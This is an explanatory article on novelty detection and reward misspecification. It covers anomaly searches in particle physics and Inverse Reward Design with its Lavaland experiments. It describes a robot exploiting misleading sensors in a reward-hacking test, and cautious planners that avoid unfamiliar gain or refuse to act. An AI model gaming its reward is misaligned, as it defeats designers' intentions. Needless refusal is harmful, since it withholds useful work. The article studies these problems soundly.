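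Suppose the theory predicts 10,000 collisions in a certain range of energies. Chance alone typically moves the observed count by about 100, so 300 extra collisions from a new particle would be an excess of three standard deviations. If a classifier discards 99 per cent of the ordinary collisions and keeps 30 per cent of the new ones, the theory predicts 100 remaining collisions, give or take 10, and the particle adds 90. The excess is now nine standard deviations, although the physicists still can't say for certain which of the remaining collisions came from the particle.

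The LHC Olympics of 2020, named after the Large Hadron Collider, tested such methods on simulated data. The organisers released three sets of about a million collisions each without saying what was in them. One contained 834 collisions involving an invented particle, one contained nothing new, and one contained a particle that could decay in two ways. Several teams found the first particle, but the other was much harder to find. Many of the methods depended on a new particle producing an excess of collisions near one mass, so they relied on a general idea of what novelty would look like.

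False alarms are a problem here too. An excess of three standard deviations has a probability of about one in 740 of arising by chance, so a search of 1,000 independent places should find at least one on average. Particle physicists usually require five standard deviations before they claim a discovery, because an excess that large has a chance probability of only about three in ten million. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues list claims that came close to this threshold and then disappeared, including a 2003 report of a five-quark particle at 4.6 standard deviations.

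A real anomaly may also have an ordinary explanation. In 2011 the OPERA experiment seemed to have measured neutrinos travelling faster than light, but the cause was faulty equipment in its timing system. In 2014 the BICEP2 team announced traces of gravitational waves from the early universe, but the signal later turned out to come from dust in our galaxy. Both anomalies correctly indicated that the analysis had left something out, but finding out what it was took further work, which the physicists had time to do.

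### What still has to be anticipated

A detector has to ignore some differences, because every new photograph differs from the old ones in some way. The builders of the insect classifier would want an alarm for a new genus but not for a larger mayfly or a brighter lamp. The Good–Turing estimate requires a similar decision about what counts as the same species. These decisions are easier than listing every possible object, but they still require foresight. If the builders train a detector to ignore colour because lamps differ, it may miss an insect that differs from known ones only in colour.

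A detector also depends on what the system measures. When the river bypasses the engineer's gauge, the reading looks ordinary, so no threshold would raise an alarm. She would need another source of information, such as a water sensor in the streets, and would have to install it before she knew the river could bypass the gauge.

The alarm must then lead to a safe response. This is easy for the insect classifier, because a specimen can wait in a jar until an expert can examine it. A moving car has no equally harmless option, and pulling over made the Cruise accident worse. To choose a fallback, the builders must anticipate the situations in which the system will use it, though they may not need to know what will trigger it.

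Dietterich distinguishes easy repairs from hard ones. If the novelty is a new category of object, the builders can collect examples and retrain the classifier. If something blocks the sensors in a new way, they may have to make the system more cautious or add another sensor. A new type of hazard may require them to work out when it occurs and add new variables to the model. According to Dietterich in 2024, people did all of this work.

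People also have to notice dangers that do not set off an alarm. In one of Dietterich's examples, a car is supposed to stay at least two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian jumps out of its way, so the car measures a distance of more than two metres and records no problem. To recognise the near miss, the system would have to estimate what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved.

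## A robot whose designers forgot about lava

A novelty detector can flag an unfamiliar input, but it does not estimate how good or bad that input would be for the system's designers. For a robot that plans its own actions, the main record of what its designers want is its reward function, a formula that scores what it does. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating this formula as evidence of the designers' wishes and trusting it only in the kinds of places they had in mind when they wrote it.

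In their example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that must drive to a target. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and for staying off the grass where possible. She does not think of lava, so the robot's score for lava is arbitrary, and it may drive straight into it. In an interview with Filan (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell told a version in which the robot will work in all 50 American states and its designers forget about Hawaii, which has lava.

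### What a written reward is evidence of

Designers usually adjust a reward function until the robot behaves well wherever they test it. *Inverse reward design* (IRD) infers what they wanted from the function they settled on, assuming they chose it sensibly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to conversation. Someone who hears that "some of the apples are red" infers that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. If Alice had not minded the robot crossing grass, she would have noticed it making pointless detours and changed the formula. But no test could have prompted her to mention lava, so the robot can't infer from her silence whether she minds it crossing lava.

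The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells the robot crosses on a map. Let w be a set of weights that might express what Alice truly wants. Once she has written her reward, the probability of w is:

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before anyone saw the written reward. φ lists the feature totals that the robot would collect in the training environment (formally, a Markov decision process without its rewards) by following the reward Alice wrote, so w·φ is the value of that behaviour if w is right. β measures how good Alice is at choosing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward she could have written. The formula makes a set of weights more probable if, judged by those weights, the written reward leads to better training behaviour than the alternatives.

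Suppose Alice could have written only two rewards. The first sends the robot around the grass, over ten cells of dirt, and the second sends it over three cells of dirt and three of grass. The true penalty is 1 for each dirt cell and either 1 or 5 for each grass cell. With β at 0.5, Alice would write the first reward 98 per cent of the time if the grass penalty were 5, and 12 per cent of the time if it were 1. If both penalties were equally likely beforehand, seeing the first reward raises the probability of the higher one from 50 to 89 per cent.

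Lava is different because neither route contains any. Its total is zero in φ and in the corresponding list for every alternative, so its weight appears only in the prior. If the prior treats the weights as independent, Alice's reward doesn't change the probability of any value of lava's weight.

### Why the robot goes around

This uncertainty does not help if the robot maximises its expected reward, because that is equivalent to using the average weight for lava. Suppose reaching a target gives a reward of 20 and each dirt cell gives −1. The direct route crosses four dirt cells and two cells of unfamiliar terrain, and the detour crosses twelve dirt cells. Each unfamiliar cell might give −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability.

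| Value of each unfamiliar cell | Direct route | Detour | Gain from the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (lava) | −4 | 8 | 12 |
| 0 (harmless) | 16 | 8 | −8 |
| +10 (gold) | 36 | 8 | −28 |

The direct route averages 16, so the robot takes it. Hadfield-Menell accepts this in the interview and says that, given what the robot knows, the lava could just as well be a magic carpet.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used a planner that considers the worst case. It samples possible weights, scores each cell by the least favourable of them, and picks the route with the highest total. In the example, the detour scores 8 and the direct route −4, so the planner chooses the detour. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which instead infers rewards from demonstrations, reports a similar result on a small grid with one uncertain tile. Planning with average rewards, the robot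 estimated values of 8.0 for crossing the tile and 5.2 for going around. When it subtracted two standard deviations for uncertainty, the value of crossing fell to 2.7 and it went around.

Adding 100 to the reward of every possible route does not change which route is best, so Alice's behaviour cannot reveal such a constant. This complicates worst-case planning, because if each sampled set of weights has its own arbitrary constant, the "worst" set may just be the one with the lowest constant. Hadfield-Menell says his first attempt at cautious planning failed completely for this reason. The remedy is to choose a reference point that must have the same value under every candidate reward. If that is the starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If it is the average behaviour from training, the robot looks for a route like the ones it took in training. The training average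 worked best in the researchers' preliminary tests, perhaps because their test maps usually contained such a route.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in simulated grids they called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. They compared how often their robot touched lava with how often a robot that followed the written reward literally did. Even with so little lava, a ten-cell route chosen without regard to it would touch some about 40 per cent of the time if the cells were scattered independently, though the researchers' maps favoured patches of the same terrain.

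| Version | What the robot perceived | Result with IRD |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A separate indicator for each terrain, including lava | Avoided lava reliably |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that agreed in training but disagreed about lava | Went less often to the deceptive cells |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers for each cell, with no lava indicator | Similar to the versions with indicators |
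| Classifier | A label of dirt, grass or target | Worse, as was the literal robot |

In the reward-hacking version, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The sensors had always agreed in training, so Alice's reward gave no evidence about which to trust. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

The side-effects version is the weaker test, because the researchers had given the robot a lava indicator. Lava was an unseen event, but the specification allowed for it even though the fictional Alice had forgotten it. In the version with raw observations, each type of terrain produced its own distribution of readings. The researchers built the written reward from 1,000 examples of the three familiar types, scored at +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The robot had no category for lava, but lava's estimated value still varied widely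 from one candidate reward to the next. This was because the training routes mainly determined how to weight the combinations of readings that familiar terrain produces, and lava produced other combinations.

The classifier discarded much of that information before planning began. It had to label every lava cell as dirt, grass or target, just as the insect classifier had to label a twig as some kind of insect. A single lava cell labelled as a target could attract the robot.

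These results show that IRD combined with worst-case planning works in a small world, but not how much the inference contributes, since the main comparison changed both the interpretation of the reward and the style of planning. A simpler robot that avoided every cell unlike those in training might have done as well in some versions.

### Gold, and places where everything is new

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. The table above shows what the robot loses by being this cautious. If the unfamiliar cells are either lava or harmless, the detour is better on average only when the chance of lava exceeds 40 per cent. If the penalty for lava were 100 a cell instead of 10, the detour would be better whenever that chance exceeded 4 per cent.

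Hadfield-Menell's answer to Filan is that people know some failures are catastrophic or irreversible, and caution accounts for this when the model does not. This argument is convincing for a robot that could be destroyed or hurt someone. It is much weaker for a program that buys plane tickets, because an unfamiliar airline might be a little worse than the usual ones or much cheaper.

The robot's caution also depends on settings unrelated to lava. In the example, the robot would cross the lava if the detour were longer than 24 cells, because the prior allowed nothing worse than −10. If the prior for a lava cell were instead a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10, the worst of ten sampled values would average about −15 and the worst of 1,000 about −32. Drawing more samples to make the calculation more accurate would therefore also make the robot more cautious.

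A robot like this may refuse to act where most things are new. Lavaland was an easy test because 95 per cent of its test cells were familiar. On a large grid with unfamiliar cells scattered independently, a robot that moves in four directions can usually find a familiar route across only if more than about 59 per cent of the cells are familiar. Below that, every long route includes something unknown, and the worst-case planner must stop or take a risk it was meant to avoid.

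*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) offers a partial answer. It describes an idealised agent that avoids causing events of a kind that has never happened before, with a probability as high as its designers like. They don't have to define which events are bad. The agent still performs at least as well as a human mentor, so pessimism need not make it useless. But computing its behaviour is practical only when it chooses among very simple models of the world.

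### When the features make lava look good

The robot can be cautious about lava only if its features distinguish lava from what it has already seen. If lava and dirt produce the same readings, the robot has the same defect as the river engineer's gauge, and it will treat lava as dirt with full confidence.

IRD may fail even when lava gives distinct sensor readings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it would probably fail if the robot perceived terrain as red, green and blue values. Suppose that grass is pure green, lava is pure red and the target is yellow, which on a screen is red plus green. If the reward is a weighted sum of the three colours, the value of yellow must equal the value of red plus the value of green. If training establishes that the target is worth +1 and grass −0.2, red must be worth +1.2. The robot has never seen lava, but the designers' assumption that rewards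 are linear makes it certain of this wrong value, so it prefers lava to the target.

A richer family of rewards would avoid this mistake but make the inference harder. Computing Z(w) exactly requires planning a route for every reward the designer could have written, so even the Lavaland experiments used approximations. Hadfield-Menell said in 2021 that existing inference methods could not track this kind of uncertainty well enough for highly capable systems.

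### Asking the designer

A robot that can ask about unfamiliar terrain can use the answer to choose its route. If one unfamiliar terrain in ten is lava and the rest are harmless, a robot that always takes the detour in the example averages 8, and one that always drives straight on averages 14. A robot that asks first averages 15.2, minus the penalty for asking.

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, developed a way to choose which questions to ask a designer. In their example, Alice trains a program to buy flights but forgets to penalise overnight ones, because the program never wrongly picked one in training. She then chooses between two reward functions, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but choosing the $8 one shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight. In simulations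 with 20 features, small questions of this kind led to better decisions in new environments than ordinary IRD after as few as five answers. A simulated person, rather than a real designer, gave the answers.

This does not solve the lava problem, because Mindermann and colleagues point out that their method cannot learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment either, as lava was. Alice can compare two routes across lava only if someone or something has put lava on the map. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (Jerry Zhi-Yang He, 2021) describes a method that looks for environments where the current reward may go wrong and shows them to the designer during development. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in new environments more quickly. But the method can propose only environments that its simulator can produce.

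*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a reward that a person has written and corrects it using people's preferences between examples of behaviour. On standard tests of reward hacking, this method did substantially better than learning a reward from preferences alone, which supports the idea that a flawed written reward is still useful evidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies caution during training instead, by having the model learn less from situations where the written reward is likely to be wrong.

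The robot can also ask for help after it has left the workshop, when the lava is in front of it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) explains that most learning algorithms try every kind of behaviour to see what works, which is acceptable only if no mistake is beyond repair. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent can do well even when some mistakes are permanent, if it can consult a mentor and apply what it learns to similar situations. Its losses from mistakes and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the time it spends working. For example, if the questions grew with the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 1,000 in its first million steps but only 10,000 in its first hundred million. However, the mentor must be available and know the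 answer, and the agent must be able to judge which situations are similar.

### What Alice still has to foresee

Alice has to accept in advance that her reward leaves things out, but she does not have to think of lava. Recent theory starts from the same assumption. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) takes the true reward to be too complex to write down exactly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls a designer's uncertainty about which formula expresses her preferences *specification uncertainty*, and assumes that she could work out the formula given enough time. That assumption fits lava well, since Alice would have penalised it if anyone had mentioned it, but it fits less well when something is so new that she has no preference about it yet.

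She also has to keep an accurate record of where she tested the robot. If the record wrongly includes lava, the robot will infer from the lack of a penalty that she doesn't mind lava. If the record omits a terrain that she did test, the robot will avoid that terrain unnecessarily. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) used small lava grids to study a related error, where the robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from.

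Finally, she has to decide what the robot should do when it is unsure. Hadfield-Menell draws this lesson from the problem of the arbitrary constants. He says "you have to say what to do in that case", because the robot cannot work it out from a reward it treats as unreliable. He compares a reward function to a contract. Contracts cannot list every contingency, so some include an "act of God" clause for events that neither side foresaw, and the parties still have to specify in that clause who pays.
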